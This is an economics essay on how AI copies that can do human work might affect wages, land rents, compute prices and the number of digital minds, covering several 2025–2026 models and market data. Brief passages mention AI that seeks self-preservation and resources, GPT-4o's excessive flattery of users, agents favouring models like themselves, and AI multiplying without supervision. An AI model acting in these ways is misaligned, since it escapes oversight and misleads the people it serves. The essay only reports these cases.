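The last part of Korinek and Stiglitz's paper describes how the transition might unfold, as a race between two ways of turning resources into workers. Machines become better at producing goods and cheaper to make, while human biology hardly changes. At first, demand from machines raises the prices of a few things they need, such as programmers' labour, and most people gain from higher productivity. Later, there are so many machines that they push up the prices of land and energy, and people who live on wages can afford less and less.

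Korinek and Stiglitz thought the human population could shrink without starvation if more and more couples decided that they could not afford to raise enough children to maintain it while giving them the space, education and prospects they wanted. The low birth rates that helped humans escape Malthusian conditions would then speed up their decline, because no similar choice would limit the number of machines. The same could happen if the rich used technology to enhance their own intelligence, because in the long run they might differ from other people as much as machines do.

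This forecast is bleak because a fixed factor, such as land, causes wages to fall while its owners collect the gains. Korinek and Stiglitz find that wages need not fall in the long run if factories can produce everything that works alongside labour, because investors then add other capital in step with the machines. Other economists have since built models in which compute grows without limit.

But a fixed factor is also unusually easy to tax. Suppose for simplicity that the human population in the example stays at 1 million, and that some people earn wages while others own the land. Before machines, total wages and total rent are 0.5 million units each. After 3 million machines arrive, human wages fall to 0.25 million and rent rises to 1 million. A government could take a quarter of the rent and give it to the workers, who would then have as much as before. The landowners would still have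 0.75 million, 50% more than before.

Taxes usually discourage whatever they fall on, so a tax on machines would lead people to build fewer of them. But a tax on the rent of unimproved land does not reduce the amount of land, and the owner still earns most by letting it to the highest bidder. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore say that governments can tax such rents without distortion, and that labour-replacing technology could then leave everyone at least as well off as before.

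The logic is sound, but few things are as fixed as land (T) is in the model. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, list spectrum rights, orbital slots, rare earth deposits and some unique datasets as possible fixed factors in an AI economy. They warn that investment can uncover new rare earth deposits, so a heavy tax on them might discourage the search. If a government cannot tell fixed factors from ordinary capital, it has to tax both at the same rate and accept some loss of growth. Governments also tax land rents much less than economic theory recommends, partly because pure rents are hard to identify and partly for political reasons. The tax also works only if the state can collect it, which is doubtful if the owners are machines it cannot control.

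### What the model leaves out

Korinek's frontier describes populations that have stopped growing, so it leaves out discoveries that keep output ahead of population. Machines that do research might make such discoveries much faster than people do. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that if land became the main constraint, and other inputs were poor substitutes for it, innovators would eventually work only on getting more out of land. Steady progress of this kind could hold incomes above subsistence, though by the formula for the Malthusian wage, the margin is small when a population responds quickly to income.

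The model also fixes the supply of land, T, forever, but machines might mine asteroids or collect sunlight in space. Korinek and Stiglitz mention energy from beyond Earth as a way to lift the limit, perhaps repeatedly. This would delay the problem for as long as the supply of resources grew faster than the machines could multiply. It might also take some pressure off farmland, but the machines' running costs would still push down the wages of people who owned nothing.

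Finally, the model assumes that machines multiply when they absorb more than they need. Korinek justifies this with Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom's argument that a sufficiently intelligent agent will seek to preserve itself and gather resources, whatever its final goals are. *The Selfish Machine*, however, compares the development of AI to the domestication of animals, in which breeders can select for docility, and questions whether even a ruthless market would favour selfish machines. It does warn that AI which reproduced without human supervision could be a grave danger.

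Human wages fall even if machines have no goals of their own. As in Hanson's model, an owner who cares only about profit adds machines until the last one earns just its upkeep, which happens here at 2.67 million machines. At 16 million, the last machine produces 0.125 units and uses 0.25, so someone must be spending land rent to keep it running. A machine that owned the land and cared only about astronomy might spend the rent on telescopes rather than on copies of itself, but the rent would still not feed any humans.

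## Where human wages settle when computers can do all work: Restrepo and Barnett

Human wages fall in Korinek's model because people and machines crowd onto the same land. Two analyses from 2025 disagree about where wages would settle, largely because only one includes land. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, leaves it out and concludes that average wages would end up no lower than before AI. Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, includes it and thinks wages will probably fall below what a person needs to live on. Both assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning computers, with robots where necessary, that can do every kind of paid work.

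### A wage measured in compute

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) describes the economy as a long list of kinds of work. Replicating an hour of a person's work takes a certain amount of compute, which differs from one kind of work to another. AGI arrives when that amount is finite for every kind of work. Restrepo also assumes that the total supply of compute grows without limit.

He then distinguishes two kinds of work. The economy cannot grow without bottleneck work, such as producing energy or growing food, which has to expand along with everything else or its price rises without limit. Supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics, can stay at a fixed amount while the economy grows, and its price stays bounded. If only people could run power stations, energy would become ever scarcer relative to everything that computers make, and the reward for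 using compute to run the stations would rise until somebody did so. Compute therefore ends up doing all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, while some supplementary work may stay entirely human.

After that, output is a sum. In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, it is

Y = A (Q + Σ CEU(s) H(s)).

Q is the supply of compute, H(s) is the number of people with skill s, and A is the output that one more unit of compute adds. CEU(s), or compute-equivalent units, is the compute needed to replicate the most compute-intensive work one of those people can do. Before AGI, an accountant and a spreadsheet each made the other more productive. In this equation, a person adds exactly as much output as the chips that could replace her, so her wage is A × CEU(s).

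Suppose one chip running for an hour adds $2 of output, and replicating an hour of an electrician's work takes 20 chips (the figures are invented). The electrician earns $40 an hour. No employer will pay more, because 20 chips do the same work for $40, and competition among employers keeps her wage from falling below that. A wedding singer does supplementary work. If replicating an hour of her work takes 50 chips, she can earn at most $100 an hour. With many singers looking for work, she might earn only $25, and nobody would automate her job because it would cost $100 to save $25.

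In an economy with 100 workers like the electrician, the workers are together worth 2,000 chips. They receive half of all income if there are also 2,000 real chips, but 1 per cent if there are 198,000, although each still earns $40 an hour. If all 100 then stopped working, output would fall by 1 per cent, which explains Restrepo's title. In the most extreme of the three scenarios in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and labour's share of US income falls from 60 to 45 per cent.

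An AI electrician also brings in $40 an hour, but all of it pays for the 20 chips. The human electrician needs no chips and keeps her $40, so Malthusian conditions in Restrepo's economy apply only to the copies.

### Why the average wage holds up

In Restrepo's model, software that does the same work with less compute lowers wages only when the improvement is uneven across jobs. If every job comes to need half as much compute, replicating the electrician's work takes 10 chips instead of 20, but each chip adds $4 of output instead of $2, so she still earns $40. If only electrical work comes to need half as much compute, each chip still adds $2 and her wage falls to about $20, unless she can do other work that is harder to replicate.

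Restrepo's proof that workers as a group do not lose uses an imaginary zone without AI. If 1 per cent of workers moved there and produced things the old way, they would produce 1 per cent of the old total output, because he assumes constant returns to scale (doubling every input doubles output). If wages outside had fallen below the old average, moving people into the zone would raise total output. In a competitive economy, no such gain goes unused, so total wages cannot be lower than they were before AI.

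But people in the zone would need land and energy, and data centre owners would bid for both. Restrepo acknowledges that the proof fails if the economy depends on other finite resources. He expects AI to expand the supply of land and energy, and he notes that wages and land rents combined would rise even if it did not. Workers who own no land would not receive the rents, so they could still be worse off.

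The zone would also need tools, which Restrepo's starting economy lacks because people produce everything in it with their labor alone. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey by Trammell and Korinek (2023, revised September 2025), shows why this matters with an example in which robots can produce goods alone and people can produce them with equipment. When robots improve, investors move their money from equipment to robots, and people have less equipment to work with. If equipment receives a third of the income in the human sector, a fourfold rise in robot productivity halves human wages. Wages rise only if the technology that helps human workers improves more than half as fast as the robots do. The example has no land and assumes constant returns to scale.

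Even if average wages hold up, some workers could lose a great deal. Restrepo compares two transitions. If compute is scarce, firms automate a worker's last remaining task only when her wage equals the cost of the chips needed to do it, so her pay changes gradually. If compute is plentiful but the software doesn't exist yet, the few people who can still do a bottleneck job earn high wages because they are scarce. A surgeon might earn $300 an hour, then see her pay drop suddenly when a program can do her work for $60.

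### Barnett's case for wages below subsistence

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, uses a standard equation with land in it:

Y = A L^a K^b W^c, where a + b + c = 1.

L is the number of workers, human and AI. K is capital such as factories and roads, W is land or another fixed factor, and A is now the general level of technology. The wage is the marginal product of labour, a × Y / L. If workers and capital both grow t-fold while land stays fixed, the wage is multiplied by t^(−c).

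In the table, a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1, technology is constant, and the wage starts at $30 an hour. The last column shows what happens if the number of workers grows and capital does not.

| Growth in workers, human and AI | Wage if capital grows equally | Wage if capital stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| None | $30.00 | $30.00 |
| Tenfold | $23.83 | $11.94 |
| Thousandfold | $15.04 | $1.89 |
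| Millionfold | $7.54 | $0.12 |

If capital grows in proportion to labour, a tenfold expansion of the labour supply cuts wages by about 21 per cent and a thousandfold expansion halves them. Better technology can offset this if it raises output from the same inputs by 26 per cent in the tenfold case and doubles it in the thousandfold case.

Barnett thinks capital might lag at first, because the world's supply of computing power doubles every few years while doubling the American railway network would be a huge project. *(Artificial) Intelligence saturation and the future of work* describes a related limit. If thinking is useful only together with physical work, extra intelligence adds less and less, however fast AI grows, and people move into physical jobs. In that model, wages may rise or fall, and may change direction as automation proceeds.

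In January 2025, Barnett guessed that human wages had a 1 in 3 chance of crashing below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years. His guesses allow for regulations that protect human workers, customers who prefer people, and AI that speeds up both construction and research. Even if wages crashed, he expects that people could still live comfortably on investments, government benefits or charity, unless they lost their property through expropriation or revolution.

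Land scarcity alone looks too weak to justify the 20-year figure. For $30 to fall to $3 in the table's second column, workers and capital would have to grow ten-billionfold with no improvement in technology. A crash by 2045 would more likely come from a shortage of other capital, which investors would have a strong incentive to relieve. But the equation fixes land's share of income at a tenth. If nothing can replace land, its share rises as other inputs multiply, and wages fall much faster than in the table.

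### Comparative advantage

A common reply is that people will always have work because of comparative advantage, the principle that both sides gain when each does what it is relatively best at. Suppose an AI copy can write 100 contracts or cook 20 meals in a day, and a person can write one contract or cook two meals. The AI is better at both, but it gives up five contracts for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only half a contract. So the person should cook, and the AI should write contracts.

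Barnett accepts this but answers that it guarantees work, not a living wage. If running a copy for a day costs $10, the labour in a meal is worth 50 cents and the person earns $1 a day, which may be too little to live on.

In *Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026), Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, points out that the reply assumes an AI which cooks has to stop writing contracts. Its owner can instead start another copy and have both, paying only to run the extra copy and giving up no contracts. If future AI replaced all workers as efficiently as current AI replaces writers of fairly dull advertising text, Kulveit says, wages could fall to a ten-thousandth of the minimum wage. Hiring anyone at that wage would not be worth an employer's trouble, and five-year-olds are hardly ever employable today for a similar reason.

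Restrepo would agree that the wage is set by the cost of the compute that replaces the worker, but he differs on what the wage buys. The cook earns $1 a day for cooking two meals, or 50 cents a meal, so her daily wage pays for the cooking of two meals. She is no poorer than before if robots and compute can also make the ingredients with no scarce input, but she is poorer if the ingredients need land that is also in demand for data centres.

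In a forum post on full automation and wages, Trammell makes the same argument about a robot that does a person's job using one kilowatt-hour of electricity. Electricity then becomes very valuable, and the owners of power plants grow rich. Under constant returns to scale, this does not make the worker worse off.

### Returns to scale and close substitutes

Trammell's post sorts the possible outcomes by whether doubling all labour and capital doubles output, and by whether machines are perfect or only close substitutes for people. The table shows how wages change when machines become abundant, assuming that all capital is of one kind.

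| | Machines are perfect substitutes | Machines are close substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Output less than doubles | Wages fall | Uncertain |
| Output doubles | Uncertain | Wages rise |
| Output more than doubles | Wages rise | Wages rise |

Barnett's case is the top-left one, and he commented under the post that its conditions almost exactly matched his own. Restrepo's equation falls under the case of perfect substitutes and constant returns, where theory does not determine where wages settle. Korinek and Donghyun Suh calculated that wages in that case would stagnate at a low level. Trammell objects that they had to choose which features of today's economy to hold constant as machines became perfect substitutes, and that other equally reasonable choices could give almost any wage.

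What happens to wages depends heavily on how closely machines substitute for people. Trammell and Korinek show that when land is fixed and all technological progress goes into making machines more productive, wages still rise if the elasticity of substitution between machines and people is below a certain value. This elasticity is the percentage by which firms increase their use of machines relative to people when people become 1 per cent more expensive relative to machines. The critical value is 20 if land receives 5 per cent of income and 10 if it receives 10 per cent. Both values are very high, and even a modest preference for human carers, athletes or priests could keep the elasticity of the whole economy below them.

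Restrepo doubts that such preferences would last. He imagines an AI therapist that knows its patient perfectly and never tires, and asks whether anyone would insist on a human one. Trammell and Korinek point out that people still spend a lot on horses and sailing boats, but the spending on horses is for riding and racing and would employ few of the horses that once pulled ploughs.

### How scarce land and compute will be

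The evidence on resources supports Restrepo's view for now. Trammell and Korinek report that natural resources receive less than 5 per cent of income, with no clear upward trend. They consider a hard limit unlikely in the foreseeable future.

Even a weak constraint matters if machines are perfect substitutes for workers, because investors respond to progress by adding machines. Trammell and Korinek consider a case in which land is fixed and technology improves steadily for people and machines alike. Output grows many times faster than it would without automation, but wages stagnate. As in Hanson's growth model, a person ends up earning only what a machine must earn to justify its price, but in this case that price does not fall. The added machines absorb the gains from better technology, as added farmers absorbed the gains from better ploughs.

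Progress does raise wages in the part of Restrepo's chapter where AI also does research, which again leaves out land. In that part, knowledge multiplies the contributions of both people and compute to output, so wages grow with knowledge. Suppose compute grows by 30 per cent a year, and ideas get harder to find at a rate that turns this into 10 per cent annual growth in knowledge. Wages would then double about every seven years, but labour's share of income would still go to zero.

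Barnett objects that such growth cannot last. At 1 per cent a year, productivity would increase by a factor of about 10^129 in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When progress runs out, he expects scarce land and energy to pull wages down as they did before the Industrial Revolution. The calculation is a good reason to think that growth must end, but it does not show when. At the same rate, productivity would less than triple in a century, so a fall in wages within 100 years depends on AI using up the possible discoveries very quickly, or on machines multiplying faster than discoveries can compensate.

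Compute is scarce today, and wages in Restrepo's model depend on it staying valuable. By one estimate in Trammell and Korinek's survey, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million AI researchers if software were as efficient as the human brain. That capacity has doubled about every ten months. At this pace, it would be enough to run one AI for each of the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers in about seven years.

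In *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, Song (2026) argues that whether compute would then lose its value depends on how much people want from it. Song's model is theoretical and uses no real data. It contains goods that AI makes, something fixed such as land, and everything else. In this model, cheaper automation can either raise or lower land rent. Suppose people have $100 of income apart from land rent and always spend as much on land as on "everything else". If they spend $60 on AI-made goods, they have $40 for everything else, so land rent is also $40. When AI-made goods get cheaper, people may buy only a few more and spend $20 on them, which doubles rent to $80. Or they may buy so many more that they spend $80, which cuts rent to $20.

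The same reasoning applies to chip owners. In Song's simulations, income from a fixed stock of chips vanishes if the chips keep improving while demand stays the same, but persists if buyers always want more than the chips can deliver. For Restrepo's electrician, this means her $40 would buy less and less land if people ran out of new uses for compute.

### Lower pay before AI outperforms people

Restrepo and Barnett both start with AI that can do everything. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) consider the transition to that point in *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, an essay for Google DeepMind's new DeepMind Institute. They argue that the economy changes most when AI systems become good at working together. Their paper *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) includes an example in which copying lowers wages even though no human loses a job.

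The example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. A firm is held back by whichever skill it lacks, so a coder alone has a competence of 1.8, while a team with equal numbers of coders and writers has a competence of 5. The two coordinators are poor at both tasks but let the teams grow from six people to seven. Before AI, each coder or writer earns 4.15 and each coordinator 2.41, in units where running one AI copy costs 1. Much of this is scarcity rent, because the number of coders is limited.

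AI then arrives that is about as good as the average person working alone. Human teams are still better, because copies of one model all have the same strengths and weaknesses and cannot compensate for one another. But firms can run as many copies as they like, and they add copies until the price of output falls to the cost of producing it with AI. Pay falls to 2.90 for coders and writers and to 1.30 for coordinators. All fourteen people still have work. Their product is also cheaper, so a worker who spends her wages on such products loses less than these figures suggest.

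If AI becomes better than every human at both tasks but no better at coordination, pay falls further, to 0.39 for coders and writers and 0.48 for coordinators, who are now scarcer. If AI instead becomes much better at coordination, it crosses a threshold beyond which a larger firm always produces more per worker. One giant AI firm then supplies the big market, and some coordinators lose their jobs.

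These numbers come from a simplified model economy, and Imas and colleagues present them as scenarios, not forecasts. In these scenarios, steady employment does not show that wages are safe. Imas expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment. The threshold seems some way off. The paper cites an estimate by Noam Brown of OpenAI that coordination among agents accounts for less than a tenth of recent frontier breakthroughs.

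### What the models take for granted

More broadly, Kulveit complains that economists represent AGI by changing a few numbers in their models while leaving the structure of the economy as it was. He thinks the mathematics is usually right and the errors are in unstated assumptions. His examples include stable property rights, human preferences that AI does not reshape, and a clear line between labour, which nobody can own, and capital, which cannot act for itself. An AI worker could fall on either side of that line. If AI systems own capital and have their own goals, their spending is consumption, which standard models don't account for.

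As an illustration, Kulveit calculates that an analysis resting on ten such assumptions, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right, holds in only 0.6 per cent of cases. This overstates the problem, because it treats the assumptions as independent and supposes that any one error overturns the result. One reader of the essay asked for a model whose conclusions fail, and doubted that AI consumers would change the forecasts of fast growth and a shrinking labour share. Kulveit named two economists' forecasts whose central assumptions he considers very unlikely, and praised Korinek for avoiding the mistake.

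Hanson had already concluded that human wages would change in much the same way whoever owned the copies. The assumption about property matters much more for people's other possible sources of income. Restrepo suggests paying a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing out its returns, and Barnett relies on investments, benefits and charity. All of these require that people, or governments acting for them, keep control of the income from compute and land after their work is no longer needed.

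## AI workers in 2026: what a copy costs and who decides how many run

In Restrepo's model, a person whose work AI can do earns no more than the cost of the compute that would replace her. That compute now has a market price for a growing range of office work. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of a word, and other firms rent out chips by the hour. These prices show what a copy costs today and what currently limits the number of copies, but not where wages would settle, because no AI system yet does every kind of paid work.

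### The cost of an hour's work

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page of one of the strongest models on sale in late 2026, lists a price of $8 per million tokens the model reads and $40 per million it writes. The previous version cost $10 and $50, the same as the first Fable 5 in June and less than half the price of Claude Mythos Preview, a model of the same class that only selected organizations could use. The price of such a model therefore fell by more than 60 per cent within the year.

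An AI agent works through a task in many steps, rereading the record of its work so far at each one. Suppose a task takes a programmer an hour, and an agent needs 100 steps and reads 50,000 tokens at each, or 5 million in all. At full price, the reading would cost $40, but Anthropic charges only $0.20 per million tokens for text stored from an earlier step. If nine-tenths of the text is stored, the reading costs $4.90. Writing 100,000 tokens adds $4, for a total of $8.90. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the median pay of American software developers at about $64 an hour in 2024, roughly seven times as much.

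The token counts in this example are invented, and measured costs vary enormously. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, used data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR records how long each task takes a person and finds the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time. Ord asked what agents cost per hour of human work they replace. His figures for three models released in 2025 are:

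| Model | Kind of task | Cost per hour of human work |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | The length it handles most cheaply | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Near the longest it can manage | $13 |
| GPT-5 | About 45 minutes | $13 |
| GPT-5 | About two hours | $120 |
| o3 | About an hour and a half, its limit | $350 |

An agent can thus be far cheaper than a person on work well within its ability and more expensive at the edge of it. Ord saw moderate evidence that hourly costs at that edge were rising exponentially, but another analysis of METR's data found that successive models had not become more expensive there relative to people. Even when the analyst capped spending on each task at 1/32 of the human cost, the length of task that agents could handle doubled about every three months. This capped result matters more for wages than the price of the hardest tasks, because it suggests that work which is expensive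 to automate one year becomes cheap soon afterwards.

METR has since proposed a measure that includes cost, the "expenditure horizon". It is the budget above which a person gets more done for the money than an agent. The Decoder reported that METR tried it on a public contest in which volunteers speed up the training of a small language model. People spent about $2,500 for each 1% improvement. Agents often did better on small budgets but fell behind as budgets grew and the remaining improvements got harder. METR's calculation includes compute for experiments and the time of any people involved, which token prices leave out.

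Human time can make up most of the cost of using an AI agent. Suppose an agent costs $13 to attempt a task that would take a developer an hour, and it succeeds half the time. If a developer paid $64 an hour needs 15 minutes to check each attempt, each attempt costs $29 and each success costs $58, almost as much as paying the developer to do the task. Making the agent free would cut the cost of a success to $32. Raising its success rate to 95 per cent at the original price would save about as much, cutting the cost to about $31, and a more reliable agent might also need less checking.

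### Do prices sit near running costs?

Open-weight models are the closest thing to a test of Hanson's prediction that competition would push a copy's pay down close to the cost of its hardware. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run copies without paying for the training.

Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, a September 2026 paper from a company that sells data on chip prices, estimates what such copies cost to run on rented chips. For two older models, Llama-2-70B and gpt-oss-120b, the compute for a million output tokens costs $0.12 to $0.35 if the chips are never idle, and $0.29 to $0.98 under more realistic conditions. An instance that writes 50 tokens a second produces 180,000 tokens an hour, so under the more realistic conditions it costs 5 to 18 cents an hour to run, which is the subsistence level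 for a modest AI worker. The same output from Fable 5.2 would cost $7.20.

Most of that difference is probably not profit. Fable 5.2 is much more capable and may need far more compute per token, and its price also has to cover research and training. Ornn compares models more fairly by matching them on their scores in a standard set of tests. Across eleven open-weight and eight closed models, the cheapest open model with a high enough score completed a task for roughly a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed one. A closed model was cheaper at some scores, and the best closed models scored higher than any open one in the sample. Developers of closed models can therefore charge a premium mainly where nobody else offers the same ability. Hanson's first upload company would have the same advantage until others found substitutes.

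Even open models do not have a single price, despite competition between providers. Some widely used ones had 18 to 22 providers on the marketplace OpenRouter in September 2026, and for each, the most expensive provider charged 1.8 to 5.6 times as much as the cheapest. Providers also differ in reliability, and some compress the model to save memory, which can make it less accurate. Customers who ran a model themselves on rented chips could pay less than any of Ornn's hosted prices, but they would need their own engineers.

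Posted prices also overstate what many customers pay. Subscribers get an allowance of use for a fixed fee and pay the per-token price only for use beyond it. The provider can change the allowance at any time.

### Cheaper copies and total spending

As the price of AI work fell, the chips that do it became more expensive to rent. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that a one-year contract for an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Firms that rent out chips by the hour had none left, and the shortage also raised the prices of memory, data centre space and gas turbines. According to the investor site Parameter, the four largest cloud companies planned to spend about $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026.

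In the contract lawyer example, a lower price raises total spending only if demand is elastic. Demand for AI work looks elastic on these figures, but they do not prove it, because the models also improved. A company that pays for an agent in 2026 but did not in 2024 may be responding more to the agent's abilities than to its price.

The market for Nvidia's A100 chip, announced in 2020, is slightly easier to interpret because the chip itself has not changed. Ornn found that between March and September 2026, the A100 capacity offered for rent grew by 13 per cent, the share in use rose from 74 to 90 per cent, and the rental price rose by 20 per cent. Customers were therefore renting about 37 per cent more A100 capacity and, at those prices, spending about 65 per cent more on it. Ornn suspects that cheap open models created much of this demand but does not claim to have shown it.

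Ornn's estimates of future rents imply that a chip's rent takes between about two and a half and nine years to halve, depending on its type, and nearly four years for the H100. That is slower than in Hanson's growth model, where computer prices halve every two years. These are analysts' estimates, and nobody is obliged to trade at them. The investor Tomasz Tunguz, by contrast, sees signs that old chips lose value when new models need newer hardware. He points to the extra cost of renting Nvidia's B200 instead of the older H200, which shrank to $0.28 an hour in November 2025, then widened to $1.80 in the months after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February. Both Ornn and Tunguz could be right if frontier models run on the newest chips and smaller open models on the old ones.

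By late November 2026, the chip shortage that had made it hard for companies to run more copies in March had eased, and chip owners were struggling to find customers. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who think some AI developers may have committed to more servers than they needed. The commentator Michael Parekh reports in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (2026) that SpaceX cut the rent on its newer Nvidia chips by nearly 30 per cent and that Anthropic gave some chips back. A few weeks of falling rents show that demand for AI work can lag behind supply, but not that it has reached a ceiling.

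### Export rules, power and human help

The supply of chips is much tighter in China. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Until then, Chinese developers could use Nvidia chips in other countries without importing them. Parekh expects the rule to free some of those chips for American companies in the short term. If so, export controls mainly change whose copies run, and they reduce the worldwide number only if chip makers produce less because they lost customers.

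Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and Huawei's best chips do less work for the same electricity.

Electricity is a small part of what a copy costs. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and servers, networks and cooling can roughly double that. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, about what American industry pays, the power costs 11 cents an hour, or 5 per cent of the chip's rental price in March. Power can still limit copying, because a chip can't run without a grid connection or a generator. The jump in gas turbine prices suggests that data centre builders were competing for ways to generate their own. When power is scarce,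 those who already have a connection earn a rent from it, as landowners do in Korinek's model.

The need for human help also varies by type of work. In October 2026, Google DeepMind said that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The figure doesn't measure how much help each change needed. If a person spends six minutes on every hour of an agent's work, she can keep ten agents busy, and an eleventh adds nothing until she works faster or the agents need less help. If she spends half an hour, she can manage only two. While this limit holds, cheaper copies make the people who steer them more valuable, just as mass production made car designers more valuable in Hanson's comparison.

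### Who decides, and what customers select

Unlike Hanson's lawyer, no AI worker in 2026 decides for itself whether to make another copy. The developer of a closed model decides whether to offer it, at what price and with what limits on use. Within those limits, customers determine the number of copies. A customer who sends a thousand tasks at once starts a thousand instances, which stop when the tasks are done. If the developer stops earning enough from the model, it can end all of the model's instances at once.

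Developers of open models give up most of this control. Ornn points out that closed models run only where their developers authorize it, while anyone using open weights can choose the provider and hardware. Licences, memory and software still limit what a given chip owner can run. Distribution is also fairly concentrated. Since September 2026, Nvidia, the dominant seller of the chips that run these models, has owned Hugging Face, the best-known site for downloading them.

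Under both arrangements, the models that customers keep paying for have the most running copies, which is selection in Lewontin's sense. Traits also pass to a successor model, though less exactly than by copying, when a developer trains it on what customers liked.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, explaining that it had relied too heavily on users' short-term approval in training. In August, it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Many users were attached to the older model's warm manner, and some said it felt like losing a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT again on February 13, 2026, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day.

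The customers' protest brought back GPT-4o after OpenAI had replaced it, and they wanted it for reasons largely unrelated to how much work it could do. Its 0.1 per cent share understates its appeal, because only subscribers could choose it, and they had to select it from a menu. A company's choice of default model can do more to determine how many copies run than users' stated preferences. OpenAI also said that feedback about GPT-4o had shaped the personality of later models, so some of what users liked may remain in them. If GPT-4o had been an open-weight model, its admirers could have kept running it.

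Businesses that buy agents select for other things, such as price, reliability and test scores. In each case, customers can reward only what they notice. In Ely and Szentes's model, other machines displace efficient ones for this reason. Today's developers can count the instances they run, so it is hard for an AI model to multiply unnoticed on their own servers, but they know less about why it behaves as it does.

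Customers may also hand the choice over to AI. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) discusses agents that shop for people and get their preferences slightly wrong. Prices still reflect what people want if the mistakes are independent, average out to zero and occur in a large market, but they drift away from those wants if the agents share a bias or somebody manipulates them. An agent that picks which model should do each part of a job is making the same kind of purchase. If agents tended to prefer models like themselves, for example, more copies of those models would run without any customer having asked for them.

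### Two forecasts of how many digital minds there will be

AI workers can compete for jobs without having experiences, but two studies address how many future systems might count as minds, though they measure different things. For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters and 20 philosophers and other academics. The survey defined a digital mind as a computer system that can have subjective experience and can be benefited or harmed at least roughly as much as a typical human.

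The median respondent gave a 90 per cent chance that digital minds are possible in principle. The median chance that somebody will have created one was 20 per cent by 2030, 40 per cent by 2040, 50 per cent by 2050 and 65 per cent by 2100. Respondents were then asked to assume that the first digital mind would be an AI system created by 2040, and to estimate how long digital minds would take to match the welfare capacity (the total capacity to be benefited or harmed) of various numbers of humans.

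| Humans matched | Median estimate | Mean, without those who answered "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 year | 12.9 years |
| 1 million | 2 years | 33.2 years |
| 1 billion | 5 years | 89.2 years |
| 1 trillion | 10 years | 497.6 years |

The means are much higher because a few respondents expected growth to take centuries or longer. Those who expected rapid growth pointed out that training a model takes far more compute than running it, so a company able to create one digital mind could immediately run thousands or millions of copies. Others thought that weak demand, government limits, public opposition or a lack of energy might slow growth.

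One argument in the responses assumes that a digital mind needs about as much computation as a human brain, perhaps 10^15 operations a second. An H100 chip performs about that many simple operations a second, so a trillion minds would need about a trillion chips. At 700 watts each, these would draw 700 terawatts, about 200 times the world's present electricity generation. A billion would draw about a fifth of it. The forecast of a trillion minds within ten years therefore requires chips and software to become hundreds of times more efficient, or a vast new supply of energy. The forecast of a billion is more plausible with present technology, though producing a billion such chips would be a huge task.

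Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who already considered digital minds plausible and important. The growth figures are also conditional. Respondents estimated how quickly copying would proceed once it started, so even someone who thinks digital minds will never exist could have given a short time.

Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, counts systems with traits that might lead people to treat them as minds, which avoids the question of whether they have experiences. Each system is scored from 1 to 3 on five traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in an environment, the ability to learn and change, and general intelligence. Its degree of "mindedness" is the square of its total score divided by 225, so a system with full marks has a mindedness of 1, and a virtual friend that scores 14 out of 15 has a mindedness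 of 0.87.

Shiller then makes two estimates. The first is based on guesses about when each possible product, such as friends, therapists, robot pets, employees and characters in simulations, will become viable and how many customers will adopt it. The second starts from projections of the world's AI chips and assumes that a small fraction of their capacity runs digital minds, each needing as much compute as Llama-2 7B, a small model from 2023. The fraction is 0.01 per cent in the moderate version and 0.1 per cent in the optimistic version, which also assumes faster growth in compute.

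| Year | From uses, median | From uses, high estimate | From compute, moderate | From compute, optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 2.3 billion | 44 million | 508 million |
| 2035 | 253 million | 20 billion | 532 million | 14 billion |
| 2040 | 561 million | 43 billion | 1.7 billion | 113 billion |
| 2045 | 874 million | 63 billion | 2.2 billion | 249 billion |

In every year shown, 0.01% of projected compute would support more minds than the median estimate of demand. Shiller concludes that what people want, and how comfortable they are with humanlike AI, will probably limit the number of digital minds more than compute will.

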